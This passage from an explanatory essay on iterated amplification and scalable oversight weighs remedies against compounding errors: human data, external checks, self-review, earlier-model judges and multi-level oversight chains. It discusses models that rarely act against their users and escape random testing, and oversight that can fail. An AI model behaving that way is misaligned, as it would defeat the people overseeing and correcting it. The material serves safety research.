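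Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his approach did not depend on it. He wanted copies that might make many mistakes but would not pursue harmful aims, so that a loss of ability would not make them unsafe. He was counting on an overseer more capable than the model, with some insight into its reasoning, and on methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. He considered both to be hard problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

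If Christiano is right that these kinds of failure can occur separately, *d* could be much smaller than the accuracy lost in training. A copy might get several per cent more questions wrong and still almost never work against its user. But accuracy tests like those in 2018 can't measure this smaller *d*, which leaves Yudkowsky's objection largely unanswered. Random testing would not settle it either, because if a model behaves badly once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

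### Comparing the remedies

Adding fresh human data is the most direct way to stop a chain from converging to its learners' prior, but such data are expensive, and people can give good answers only to questions they can handle. In amplification, the most useful new data may be demonstrations of how to split unfamiliar questions and combine the replies, with extra examples of rare cases.

Checks from outside the model, such as a calculator, a laboratory test or a program that verifies proofs, can remove bad answers before training. If a check catches 90% of them, the 300*h*² in the cycle becomes 30*h*², which raises the limit on *d* from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 120. But when *d* is 0.05%, the stable error level falls only from 0.061% to 0.051%, because a check before training can't remove the errors that training adds. The designer therefore needs to test the trained model as well.

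A check can also narrow what the model learns. Suppose 10% of good answers take an unusual approach, and the check wrongly rejects half of these but only 5% of the other good answers. If each model trains on its predecessor's answers that passed the check, the unusual ones fall below 0.5% of good answers after five rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtering by people to future work, so their results don't show how it would interact with keeping old data.

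Using a model to check its own work is risky. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that repeated self-revision usually stops helping after a few attempts, and that a model's faulty assessment of its own work can reinforce a wrong belief.

An earlier model makes a somewhat better judge because it lacks the mistakes that training has added since. The designer can give both versions the same questions and investigate where their answers differ. This won't reveal errors that the earlier model already had, and the earlier model may be too weak to judge the newer one, though giving it more calls can help. In one design from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the amplified system oversees the model in training whenever there is a change in the system the model is learning to imitate.

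If the gap in ability between the two models is too large, the designer could put intermediate judges between them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how many levels work best in a chain where each system oversees the next, stronger one. Each added level makes the gaps smaller but adds another place where oversight can fail.

They used chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system. Their formula then gives oversight a 9% chance of success with one level, 25% with two, 33% with four and 23% with ten. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable system, one level is best. The calculation assumes that failures at different levels are independent, but successive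 models may well inherit the same mistakes.

The designer can also train less often, using deeper trees between rounds. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions, and the finished model should represent six levels of splitting. Suppose again that each training round adds a shared failure on one question in a million, and that any wrong subanswer ruins the result.

| Training plan | Calls per training answer | Answers ruined by shared errors |
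|---|---|---|
| Six rounds, one level each | 11 | 11% |
| Three rounds, two levels each | 111 | 1% |
| Two rounds, three levels each | 1,111 | 0.1% |

Each step down the table takes about ten times as many calls per answer and cuts shared failures to about a tenth. The deeper trees also need votes at every call. Without them, ordinary slips could ruin more answers than the extra training would have ruined.
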